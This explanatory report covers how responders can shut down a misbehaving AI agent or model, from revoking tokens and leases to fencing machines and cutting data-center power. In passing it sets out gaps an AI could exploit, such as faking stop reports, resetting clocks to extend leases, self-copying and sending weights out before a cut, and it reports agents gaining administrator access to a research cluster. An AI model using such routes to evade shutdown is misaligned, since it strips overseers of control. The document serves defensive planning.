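| Revocation notice to a subscribed service at Microsoft | Almost immediate, but up to 15 minutes |
| Access policy or group membership at Microsoft | Up to a day, or 2 hours for some policy updates |

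Removing the agent from a group, though tidy, is probably the worst way to cut off its access in an emergency. At Google, removing a member is generally slower to take effect than adding one. Responders will usually do better to deny access directly to the agent's own identity. When a change has to apply immediately, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

They should also suspend that identity rather than delete it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving every agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that revoking its access doesn't erase the records of what it did. Responders who are still searching for other pathways need those records.

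### Stopping the agent program

The wholesaler's staff or the cloud company can stop the agent program on the rented machine. Normally they signal it to close, then force it to stop if it doesn't. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, gives a program 30 seconds by default to finish what it is doing, though the wholesaler may have set a longer period. An agent can make several payments in 30 seconds, so responders may prefer to force it to stop immediately and accept the risk of a half-finished transaction.

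People stopping an agent shouldn't rely on the cancel button in its framework, the ready-made software used to build agents. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used open-source frameworks, using small programs that involved no AI model. None of the six had controls that fully did what their names imply, and actions could take effect after a framework had reported that a run was canceled or timed out. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve every action before it takes effect, though it can stop only the actions that pass through it.

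Zhu and Wang explain why such reports mislead. Suppose the agent has put a payment job in a queue on another company's system. The wholesaler asks to cancel the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's first token, and sees the program exit. All three observations are correct, yet the job is still in the queue, and a worker program elsewhere can pick it up and make the payment. The confirmation shows only that some service accepted a request to cancel. MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, both treat cancellation this way.

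In three of Zhu and Wang's test runs, canceling the task or ending the authority behind it did not prevent an action that was already scheduled. In two runs that also had a block at the receiving service, the service rejected the same kind of action. These were small tests without real cloud providers, but they support placing a block where the action would take effect as well as where the agent starts.

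Killing every worker program isn't always a good substitute, because a worker may also be serving another agent that has done nothing wrong. Zhu and Wang would let that worker continue only if it switches to permissions that don't depend on the agent under the order.

Some newer products combine these steps. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever an environment restarts, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Deleting the environment prevents a frozen agent from resuming. NVIDIA also offers Sentry, a hardware monitor that runs separately from the machine it watches. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. That figure applies to an agent inside NVIDIA's own environment, not to a job the agent has already handed to someone else.

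### Stopping the model servers and the account

The model provider controls its model servers, although a cloud company may have to act if it hosts the model. Engineers first stop the traffic router from sending new requests to those servers. They then end the processes that hold the weights in memory and block anyone from loading the same version again. In an emergency they can cut off answers in progress, which they would let the servers finish during planned maintenance. How long this takes depends mainly on the number of servers and how fast the cloud accepts commands.

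The wholesaler's program and any copies of the model elsewhere keep running.

Suspending the cloud account affects more of the wholesaler's own systems, including machines that the agent started without permission. The cloud company can suspend any customer's account. A firm with many AWS accounts can also apply a policy that denies all actions across its organization. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* suggests also ending open sessions and disabling sign-in so that an intruder can't return.

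Responders need to know what an account suspension does before they ask for one. It may block sign-ins and new commands but leave existing machines running. It may also lock out the staff who are trying to list and stop those machines. It is therefore usually better to copy any machines that hold evidence, stop all the machines, and then suspend the account. These steps will also stop unrelated services in the account, and they will not affect accounts with other cloud providers.

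### Why stopped software comes back

Companies usually run large services with an orchestrator, a program such as Kubernetes that keeps comparing the number of running copies with a target the company has set. If the target is 50 copies and a responder kills one, Kubernetes starts another, often within seconds, just as it would after a crash.

Other automatic systems can have the same effect. A queue that gets no confirmation of a finished job hands the job to another worker. An autoscaler adds machines when work builds up, as it does when someone stops the workers. If a whole region stops responding, failover software may start the service in another one. Clouds also recover from failures of individual machines. According to an older description from Microsoft, its platform recreates virtual machines (software-defined computers that share a physical server) on healthy servers when it determines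 that a server has failed.

Two examples occurred on Azure on consecutive days in September 2026. On September 29, part of the system behind Azure OpenAI in Sweden lost its connections to a database. Its instances failed their health checks, and the platform repeatedly restarted them automatically "by design". Adding instances and computing power did not solve the problem. Microsoft's engineers ended the loop by changing the health check, more than five and a half hours after customers first had trouble.

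On September 30, some network gateways restarted and couldn't get their settings from Azure. After about 30 minutes, they loaded the last settings that had worked and reconnected. This was useful in an outage, but if responders had deliberately withheld the settings to keep a system offline, the same feature could have reconnected it half an hour later.

Responders therefore have to change the target before they stop the machines:

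1. Pause the autoscalers, scheduled jobs, queues and failover rules.
2. Set the target to zero in every region. If a deployment tool regularly reapplies settings from a stored file, change the file too.
3. Kill whatever is still running.
4. Watch the count for long enough to catch a delayed restart.

### Ten thousand machines and a one-hour token

An example with invented numbers shows how these delays combine. A system runs on 10,000 machines, each holding a signed token that lasts one hour. The cloud accepts 500 stop commands a minute, because clouds limit the rate of commands to prevent overload. A single command can sometimes cover many machines, which would make the job faster.

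Stopping all 10,000 machines at 500 a minute takes 20 minutes. The machines run for an average of 10 minutes after the first command, or about 1,700 machine-hours in total. Responders should therefore start with the machines that have the most dangerous access.

This assumes that nothing restarts. Suppose the orchestrator's target is still 10,000 machines and it can start 500 replacements a minute. After 20 minutes the responders have stopped 10,000 machines, but 10,000 are still running. If they set the target to zero first, 5,000 remain after 10 minutes and none after 20.

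A token may keep working after its machine is shut off, because a copy may exist on a machine that nobody has found or in a job that another service has accepted. The table shows when the last token stops working, counting from the start of the sweep.

| What responders do | Last token stops working |
|---|---|
| Refuse renewals from the start | Minute 60 |
| Refuse renewals from the start, but the change takes 7 minutes to reach every region | Minute 67 |
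| Refuse renewals only after stopping the last machine | Minute 80 |
| Refuse renewals from the start, with tokens that last five minutes | Minute 5 |
| Refuse renewals from the start and notify every service to reject existing tokens, with a 15-minute delay | Minute 15 |

In the first case, if the machines had renewed their tokens at evenly spread times, about 6,700 of the 10,000 tokens would still be valid when the last machine stopped. Someone watching only the machine count would report success at minute 20, although the remaining tokens could still give access for up to 40 more minutes.

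Revoking credentials before sweeping the machines saves 20 minutes and takes no extra work. Five-minute tokens would end access even sooner, but the 10,000 machines would have to renew 2,000 tokens a minute instead of about 170 during normal operation, and a short failure at the issuer would soon stop all of them. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. Notifying the services avoids these problems, but it works only for services that can receive and act on a notice.

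### When the cloud stops taking commands

Most of these commands go through the control plane, the part of a cloud that takes instructions to start, stop and configure machines. The machines can run without it, so if the control plane fails, the AI system may keep working while responders lose the means to stop it.

Part of this happened at AWS on October 19 and 20, 2025, in its Northern Virginia region. A software fault erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that machines already running stayed healthy. But the system that manages the physical servers could no longer complete its regular checks, so its links to them began to time out. Once a server's link had timed out, AWS could not change the state of the machines on it until the server re-established the link.

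AWS restored the database's addresses after about two and a half hours. So many servers then tried to reconnect at once that the management system stalled, and AWS had no established procedure for getting it working again. All the servers had reconnected by 5:28 a.m., more than five and a half hours after the failure began. During the recovery, AWS limited the rate of requests, so customers trying to launch machines got "request limit exceeded" errors. It didn't lift the last of those limits until the afternoon.

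Other tools that responders would have needed also failed that night. For about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the AWS console, including some trying to reach other regions. The service that issues temporary credentials had errors, and for almost three hours customers couldn't open a support case. A firm with a dangerous agent in Virginia might therefore have been unable to stop it or to ask AWS for help through the usual channel. AWS does not report how many stop commands failed, and its account is mostly about failures to launch new machines.

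An Azure outage in February 2026 affected commands to stop virtual machines. Starburst's *Several Galaxy accounts are having issues to start clusters on Azure* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Microsoft warned of errors in virtual machine operations "such as create, delete, update, scaling, start, stop". The outage was caused by a security measure, an automatic job to shut off anonymous access to storage, which ran on accounts that needed that access. Microsoft had planned to apply it one region at a time, but bad data caused it to run across all public regions in a relatively short time.

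The repair then caused a second failure. As services recovered, a burst of delayed work overloaded the system that gives Azure programs their identities, first in the East US region and then, through aggressive retries, in West US. For about six hours, customers there had trouble obtaining identity tokens and creating, updating or deleting some resources. Engineers added capacity twice, but the backlog overloaded it both times. They finally removed all traffic, let the machines recover and gradually restored the load, according to Microsoft's preliminary review.

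An emergency stop would also send a burst of commands. If a responder's script sends 10,000 commands and immediately repeats each one that fails, it could prolong the outage that is blocking it. Scripts should wait longer after each failure and send the most important commands first. Providers can help by reserving capacity for stop commands. Microsoft is working on similar protections after its existing limits did not sufficiently protect critical requests in a network control plane during the September 30 failure. It expects to finish them in June 2027.

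None of these outages coincided with an order to stop an AI system, so they don't show how often the two would occur together. But the two may be related. OpenAI's agents overloaded the company's package store weeks before anyone connected the agents with the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that overloaded a control plane would both cause the emergency and obstruct the response.

For more than ten hours on December 22, 2025, Azure customers had trouble with the service that grants and removes administrator roles. Their attempts to deactivate a role could fail, although some succeeded on a second try. Microsoft reports that roles due to expire still did so on time. Leases, which are permissions to run that end automatically unless someone renews them, are attractive mainly because they can expire even when manual commands fail.

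## Confirming the stop, and permissions that expire by themselves

Suppose responders tell 100,000 machines to stop, and 99,900 reply that they have. The other 100 don't reply. Some may have crashed or lost power. Others may have lost only their network connection and still be running the model, and a few may be slow to reply. The responders can't tell these cases apart over the network.

### Why silence doesn't prove a stop

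Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because any service that runs on many machines must decide when one of them has failed. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a group of machines must agree on a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to record or discard a transaction, and there is no limit on how long a machine or a message can take. If even one machine might stop without warning, any procedure that makes no random choices might never reach an answer.

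The other conditions favor agreement, since every message eventually arrives intact and no machine sends false information. But the machines have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use time-outs, and they receive no notice when one of them fails. They therefore can't distinguish a failed machine from a very slow one. The proof shows that, as long as both answers are still possible, delaying one machine's next step by the right amount can keep them both possible. Repeating such delays can keep the group undecided forever.

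Fischer and colleagues accepted that the problem might be solvable in practice, but only with realistic assumptions about timing. In 1996, Chandra and Toueg showed in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* that a group can reach agreement even if its failure detector, the software that lists machines that seem to have crashed, keeps making mistakes. Usually each machine regularly sends a short "alive" message, and the detector lists a machine when its message is overdue. If the message arrives late, the detector takes the machine off the list and allows it more time in the future.

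Under their procedures, wrong guesses can delay the group's decision but can't lead two machines to decide differently. Responders in an AI emergency have no such protection. If they count a machine that hasn't answered in time as stopped and it is still running, they have missed a copy. They should list such a machine as unknown until they have evidence that doesn't depend on its answer.

A reply can mislead them too. Both papers cover machines that crash but not machines that send false reports. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent with that much control over a machine could make it report a stop that never happened.

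Ordinary management software can also make a running program appear to have stopped. When Kubernetes loses contact with a machine, it marks the programs there as "Terminating" or "Unknown". An operator can then force their deletion, but according to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, this removes a program's record without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended. Kubernetes may then start a replacement while the original is still running. For a similar situation, Red Hat's *Detach volumes after non-graceful node shutdown* tells operators to shut the machine down, check its status and continue only if it is completely off.

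### Fencing a machine that doesn't answer

Isis was an early toolkit for programs spread over many machines. If it wrongly marked a program as crashed, it forced the program to crash, which made the label correct. Fencing does the same from outside by cutting an unreachable machine off from power, storage or the network, so that nobody needs to know whether the machine was still running.

Most cluster operators fence machines to protect shared data, and cutting off the network or a shared disk can be enough for that. It isn't enough for compute severance, because a machine without a network can't send a payment but can keep computing with the weights in its memory, and it can resume its work if someone reconnects it. Cutting its power ends the computation. Fencing software usually offers both "reboot" and "off" commands, and responders need "off" because a rebooted machine may load the model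 again.

Red Hat's *Fencing* sets out several rules for the devices that do this:

- They must not rely on the network that the cluster itself uses, because a failure of that network is one of the main reasons for fencing.
- At least one device for each machine must have a separate power supply. If a controller inside the machine loses power along with it, the operator again gets only silence.
- No device may depend on the target working properly. Logging in to a machine and telling it to shut down may be acceptable in a test but never in production.

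A fencing device also gives better evidence of the stop than the machine itself does. If an independent power switch reports that it has cut the supply to a server, the responder doesn't have to trust anything running on that server. But if the switch's records pair the server with the wrong outlet, the report is wrong and the responder has turned off some other machine.

The wholesaler with the invoice agent has no power switch for its rented computer. SUSE, another supplier of cluster software, counts commands to an outside management system, such as Amazon's EC2, as a form of fencing. These commands go through the cloud's control plane and fail if it fails. SUSE also lists watchdogs, timers that reset a machine unless its software keeps restarting the countdown. A watchdog needs no outside message to act.

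### How a lease works

Leases apply the same principle to permission. Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced them in *Leases* to keep copies of files consistent. In their example, a workstation fetches a program file from a server along with a ten-second lease, and can use its copy for those ten seconds without checking with the server again. Before anyone can change the file, the server must get the workstation's approval or wait for the lease to run out. If the workstation is unreachable, the server waits until the lease expires and can then treat the old copy as out of use without receiving any message.

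A lease on an AI system's permission to run would work like this:

1. A machine asks a renewal service for permission to run the system.
2. The service checks that the system is still authorized and grants a lease of L seconds.
3. The machine runs until the lease is nearly over, then asks again.
4. To stop the system, responders tell the service to refuse all further renewals.
5. Each machine stops when its current lease runs out, whether it received a refusal or no reply at all.

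The worst case is a machine that renewed just before the revocation. If it starts counting when the grant arrives, it stops after L seconds plus the message's delay, plus any error in its clock. Gray and Cheriton had the holder make the correction itself:

*usable term = granted term − delivery and processing time − allowance for clock error*

If delivery takes half a second and the clock allowance is another half second, a machine that subtracts both from a 60-second lease uses only 59 seconds, while one that makes no correction could run for 61. A machine can also count from the moment it sent its request, so that a slow reply shortens its lease instead of extending it. Responders can start counting down only when every server that grants renewals has received the order to refuse them.

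Leases tolerate crashes and lost messages but depend on accurate clocks. If the machine's clock runs 10% slow, a 60-second lease lasts nearly 67 seconds. Ordinary clocks are far more accurate than that, but an agent that can reset the clock could extend its lease indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee does not cover this kind of failure.

A program may also check its lease, pause, and then carry on after the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, gives the example of a program that freezes for longer than its lease while its memory manager clears unused memory. etcd, a database that many systems use for coordination, comes with two small programs that reproduce the fault and demonstrate a remedy. Each request carries a number from the lease, and the service receiving it rejects numbers that are out of date. The wholesaler's bank could reject a late payment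 this way. After a revocation, someone would have to tell the bank that the latest number is no longer valid, since no newer lease would replace it.

The remedy protects the bank account but doesn't stop the computation. Stopping it requires something other than the agent program to enforce the expiry on the machine, because a compromised program could ignore its own lease. A watchdog, or a management controller that the agent can't alter, would be better. Even then, the lease applies only to machines in the scheme. Someone who has stolen the weights can run them on other hardware without asking for a renewal.

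### A 60-second lease on 100,000 machines

If 100,000 machines each renew once every 60 seconds, the renewal service handles about 1,700 requests a second. When responders revoke the permission, the machines have an average of 30 seconds left on their leases. Half stop within 30 seconds and the rest by about 60. Together, they run for about 830 machine-hours after the permission is revoked. Sending stop commands at the earlier example's rate of 500 a minute would take 200 minutes. The lease also stops the 100 machines that nobody can reach, if it works properly on them.

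The drawback, as with short-lived tokens, is that an outage of the renewal service has the same effect as a revocation. If the service fails for longer than 60 seconds, every healthy machine stops too. Even a 30-second failure would stop half of them if they each waited until the last moment to renew.

Renewing halfway through the lease leaves time to retry. The service handles about 3,300 requests a second, and each machine always has between 30 and 60 seconds left on its lease. An outage of less than 30 seconds stops no machines, one of 45 seconds stops half of them, and one of 60 seconds stops them all. But after a revocation, machines take an average of 45 seconds to stop, up from 30.

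A longer lease lets machines keep running through a longer outage of the renewal service, but it can delay an emergency stop by the same amount. With a one-hour lease, the service would need to handle only about 28 renewals a second and could be down for almost an hour before every machine stopped. A dangerous system could also keep running for an hour. The AWS database failure of October 2025 lasted about two and a half hours. If a renewal service had depended on that database, either lease would have run out on every machine.

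The service that issues leases needs spare capacity to recover from a long outage, because all 100,000 machines then request a new lease at once. A service that can handle only 1,700 requests a second needs 59 seconds to answer them all, and by then the first machines are about to send their next requests. A few failed requests and retries could keep it from ever catching up.

The renewal service also becomes a target. Anyone who can take it offline can stop the whole system, and anyone who steals the key that signs its leases can keep machines running after a revocation. Operators could limit the damage by using several independent services, but each would then have to receive the order to stop.

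### Licenses built into chips

An operator can't enforce a software lease on a machine it doesn't control, so several researchers have proposed making the AI chip itself depend on a license that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that only this approach would work for chips in unknown locations, since their owners could shield them from an "off" signal. A chip that needs a regular "on" signal stops if the signal doesn't arrive.

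Petrie's design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as addition or data routing. To get permission, a block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes use, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working, which makes the chip's results useless.

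An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 data-center chip. The allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a chip that responders have switched off couldn't restart without a new license.

Two features limit the design's use in an emergency. Each license allows a set number of operations rather than a set time, so one sized for a day at full speed would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of that speed. Petrie also suggests licenses lasting days, to give owners time to restore a broken connection. Shorter licenses are possible, but every block needs its own, so 60-second licenses for 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would require about 1.7 million signatures a second. The design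 is better suited to disabling stolen or smuggled chips over days than to stopping an agent within a minute.

A chip license also covers the whole chip, so withholding it stops every model and all other work running there, including other customers' work. Petrie mentions licenses tied to particular weights or approved workloads, but only as future work.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would be more selective. In *Part II* of a series on the idea, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe an additional processor that monitors an AI chip's activity and checks it against rules that authorized parties can update. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip. The enclosure needs to reveal tampering if the purpose is only to verify past use, but to enforce rules on future use, it must be able to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets around the rules.

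None of this stops a chip today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts hardware off-switches among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The H100 does contain some of the parts:

- keys that the manufacturer fused into the chip;
- a startup check that accepts only signed firmware, the low-level software that runs a device;
- a way to prove to an outsider what firmware the chip is running;
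- counters that track operations, memory use and power.

It does not make operation depend on a current license. Its counters are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia built them for debugging, not to withstand an owner who wants to falsify them.

Firmware might be the quickest route. Petrie and Aarne think an update could make some existing chips require occasional authorization, although a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. Someone would also have to get the update onto chips whose owners may not want it. Retrofitting existing equipment with additional processors would take longer, and new circuits can't be built into chips already made. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with these circuits built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in leading AI development. Older chips could still run models after that.

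Some proposals slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip with an expired license falls back to 1% of its performance. That would ruin a large training run, but 100,000 chips at 1% still provide as much computing as 1,000 chips at full performance. To cut off an AI system, an expired license would have to stop the chip altogether.

### Checking from outside

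Without such chips, responders need evidence from equipment that the AI system doesn't control. The simplest is a power meter. If a meter on one server reads zero, that server isn't computing. A meter for the whole building is much less informative unless someone has cut power to the entire site, because one server's draw is too small to stand out. Power readings can reveal that a large cluster is still running when it should be off, but they don't show which model a machine is running. Ansari found no published figures for how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as AI training.

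Software can combine power readings, network traffic and chip activity to guess what kind of work is running. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests were run in cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to disguise their work. The 95% figure is also for detecting training, and a system under a stop order may be doing only inference.

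In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to record what enters and leaves. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor keeps the hashes and can later require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The taps also rewrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide messages, such as its timing.

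This could catch a supposedly stopped system that was still answering requests or sending out results. It would not directly detect one that kept computing without sending anything out. It also depends on guards or sensors to ensure that no connection is left untapped, and it doesn't cover computers elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

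Inspectors can go into a data center now, if the owner lets them. They can count chips, check that particular servers are off, seal them and install cameras. They can't tell what a running server is computing by looking at it, and they can't be everywhere at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that this kind of access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

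Showing that no undeclared work ran is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data center declares what each chip did, and a verifier checks the declarations, partly by rerunning a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The method was developed for large training runs and is much weaker against a few running copies of a model. In one day, 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours. If the accounts cover 99% of them, the remaining 24,000 could keep 1,000 chips busy all day. That is enough to run 125 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, at eight chips each. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, because the monitors must know about all inference. They suggest keeping the weights inside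 a data center and watching it closely.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines taps and random audits with guards, memory wiping, and sensors for radio signals and sound. Wiping is useful after a stop because it removes weights still in a server's memory, but it also destroys evidence.

Cankaya designed the system for rival governments, and it works partly by deterrence. A government that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time, so even a modest chance of discovery may deter it. Responders can't count on deterring an AI system that is already under a stop order and may have little to lose. They need to find every copy, and random audits are inefficient at finding rare ones. If one record in 10,000 comes from a forbidden copy, an audit of 1,000 random records has less than a 10% chance of including one. Raising the chance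 to 95% takes about 30,000 records.

When an audit finds a mismatch, the cause may be innocent. Cankaya's examples are a cosmic ray flipping a bit and auditing software misjudging an unusual case. Governments in a treaty would need an agreed procedure for investigating a mismatch before they accused anyone. In an emergency, it is safer to assume that a copy of the AI may be running and fence the machine before investigating.

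### What one missed copy could do

AI systems have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests, but there is no widely known case of one sustaining a growing population of copies outside tests. Such growth would make an incomplete stop much less useful. If a stop misses one copy out of 100,000, and each copy can start another every hour, there will be 2 copies after one hour, 4 after two, and 64 after six. After about 17 hours there will be more than 100,000 again.

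Finding more of the copies at the start delays the system's growth only a little. If the copies double every hour and responders miss one instead of two, the system needs just one extra hour to reach any given size. To shrink the population, responders have to remove more than half of the copies every hour. If 100 copies double to 200, removing 40% leaves 120, while removing 90% leaves 20.

Hardware would limit such growth, because every copy of a large model needs chips to run on. At one eight-chip server each, 64 copies need 512 chips, and 100,000 copies need 800,000. Moving the weights also takes time, with a 1,000-gigabyte file needing over 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A small model needs much less hardware and time. An agent program can copy itself in seconds, but each new copy still has to send requests to a model, and the model's provider can refuse them.

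## Cutting the network and the electricity

When software commands fail, responders can still unplug cables and cut power. This works even on machines that no longer respond to commands, but someone has to reach the right equipment, most of which belongs to the data center's operator. Engineers also design data centers to keep running when a cable breaks or the power fails, so a single cut often doesn't stop the machines.

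### From one rack to a whole building

The smallest useful step is to cut off one rack, a cabinet that holds anything from a few servers to a few dozen. Staff can unplug the rack's network switch, which leaves its servers computing without a connection, or they can turn off its power. Racks usually have two power feeds so that the servers keep running if one fails, and staff have to turn off both. Cutting off one rack barely affects other customers, but staff must know which rack to go to.

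Staff can also isolate a whole building by disconnecting it from its network carriers, the companies whose cables bring in outside traffic, but every server inside keeps running.

Staff inside the building can shut down everything in it by opening the breakers between the backup batteries and the servers. The servers then stay off even if the building still has power. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, mainly for firefighters, that cuts power to the whole room. Many operators omit the button where electrical codes allow, because pressing it by mistake takes every customer offline. Staff could turn off the cooling instead and let the servers shut themselves down as they overheat, but that takes longer and may damage them.

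The utility can disconnect a building from the grid without entering it, by opening switches at a substation. This alone usually doesn't stop the computers, because the building has its own power supply.

### Isolating a building from the network

A large data center usually buys connections from several carriers, whose cables enter at different points so that a single digging accident can't cut them all. It may also have private links to the company's other buildings, a separate network for repairs, and a cellular or satellite connection in case the others fail. The building's operator can unplug all of these, most of them in the room where the carriers' cables meet.

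Without the operator's help, responders have to go to the companies at the other end of each cable. Colgan and colleagues list transit providers, which carry traffic across the internet, and internet exchanges, where networks connect to exchange traffic. Responders would have to contact many private firms to block every path, and missing one path could defeat the effort. Over one missed 10-gigabit link, a copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example could leave the building in under 14 minutes. Over a 100-megabit cellular connection, the same copy would take about 22 hours, but an agent program and a few stolen credentials could leave in seconds.

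If responders plan to cut both the network and the electricity, they should cut the network first. A building that loses grid power can run on batteries for at least a few minutes, and copying the same model out over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes only 20 seconds. Cutting the network also ends the responders' own remote access, so they need people on site before they do it.

### What happens when the grid feed goes dead

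Suppose a utility disconnects a data center that has ordinary backup equipment.

1. Components inside the servers hold enough charge to keep them running for some milliseconds. Occam Edge, in *Dark Gigawatts*, notes that NVIDIA's newest server hardware includes extra capacitors, which smooth the sharpest swings in a training run's demand.
2. In under a second, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the servers to batteries.
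3. Diesel generators start and take over, usually within about a minute. The batteries only have to last until then, so most hold a few minutes' worth of power.
4. The generators run until their fuel is gone. Tanks often hold enough for a day or two, and trucks can refill them.

People inside the facility hardly notice any of this. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at AWS, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that it "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

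The type of UPS affects how staff would turn the power off. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs. Centralized units serve 2 to 5 megawatts each, so a few dozen breakers control a large building. Other data centers put a 3-to-4-kilowatt unit in each rack, and a 100-megawatt building would need nearly 30,000. The third design uses a spinning flywheel, which keeps supplying electricity while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

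In an emergency, it would be quicker to block the generators from starting, then open the grid switch and let the batteries run down. Switching off 30,000 small batteries by hand would be impractical.

| Power source | How long it can run the servers | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | Indefinitely | The utility, or the data center's staff |
| Batteries or flywheel | Seconds to minutes | The data center's staff |
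| Diesel generators | A day or two, longer with deliveries | The data center's staff; anyone who can stop the fuel trucks, eventually |
| On-site gas turbines or fuel cells | As long as gas arrives | The plant's operator, or the gas supplier |

Stopping the fuel trucks would work, but slowly, because the generators would run until their tanks were empty. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site at full load uses about 170,000 gallons a day, or around 20 tanker trucks' worth. The police could easily block that many trucks, but with two days of fuel already in the tanks, the system would have time to send out more than 200 copies of that model over a single 10-gigabit link.

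Some sites hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel. A responder who closed the gas valve at such a site would likewise leave it running on diesel. xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis has gas turbines and batteries, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), although the batteries are there to smooth out swings in power.

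### Backup power in Northern Virginia

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Several such cases have occurred since 2024 in Northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centers.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment cleared all of them properly, but data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts still moved to backup power. NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them.

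Many of those controls counted disturbances. A typical setting moves a building to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed off it for hours.

A bigger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports that a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. A first group of data centers switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, and a second group, drawing about 1,100 megawatts, then left the grid too. In all, demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%, in the largest such event PJM had seen.

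These events are good evidence that backup power works, even when many buildings need it at the same moment. They are weaker evidence of how long it can last against opposition, since nobody was trying to stop the generators or the fuel. A fire at a Loudoun County substation in the summer of 2025 is more informative about duration. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environmental agency, reports that the data centers served by the substation used backup power for several days.

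During a heat wave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This is the closest thing to an official practice of taking data centers off the grid, and officials expect the data centers to keep computing during it.

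### What a sudden cut does to the grid

Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators briefly produce too much power and speed up, which pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or trigger further disconnections.

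In July 2026 the rise in voltage caused the second group of data centers to disconnect, but neither Virginia event seriously disrupted the grid. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage reached 7% above its nominal level. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, equipment that raises it. In 2026 PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standard allows.

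An emergency cut to one 100-megawatt building would remove about 0.1% of the load PJM was carrying that morning, which is too little to matter to the grid as a whole, but a cut to a large training site could matter. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) compares the demand of a single campus to that of a mid-sized city and reports that it can swing by hundreds of megawatts in seconds as the chips work in step, so grid operators near such a campus already have to handle large changes. A deliberate cut should be easier to handle than an unexpected change, because the grid operator can lower generation at the same time.

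The second wave in July 2026 suggests that cutting off one very large site might raise the local voltage enough for neighboring sites to switch themselves to backup power. Those sites would keep running, but grid operators would have to correct a much larger imbalance than they had planned for. They would also have to return the sites to grid power gradually, because a sudden return of so much demand can disrupt the grid too.

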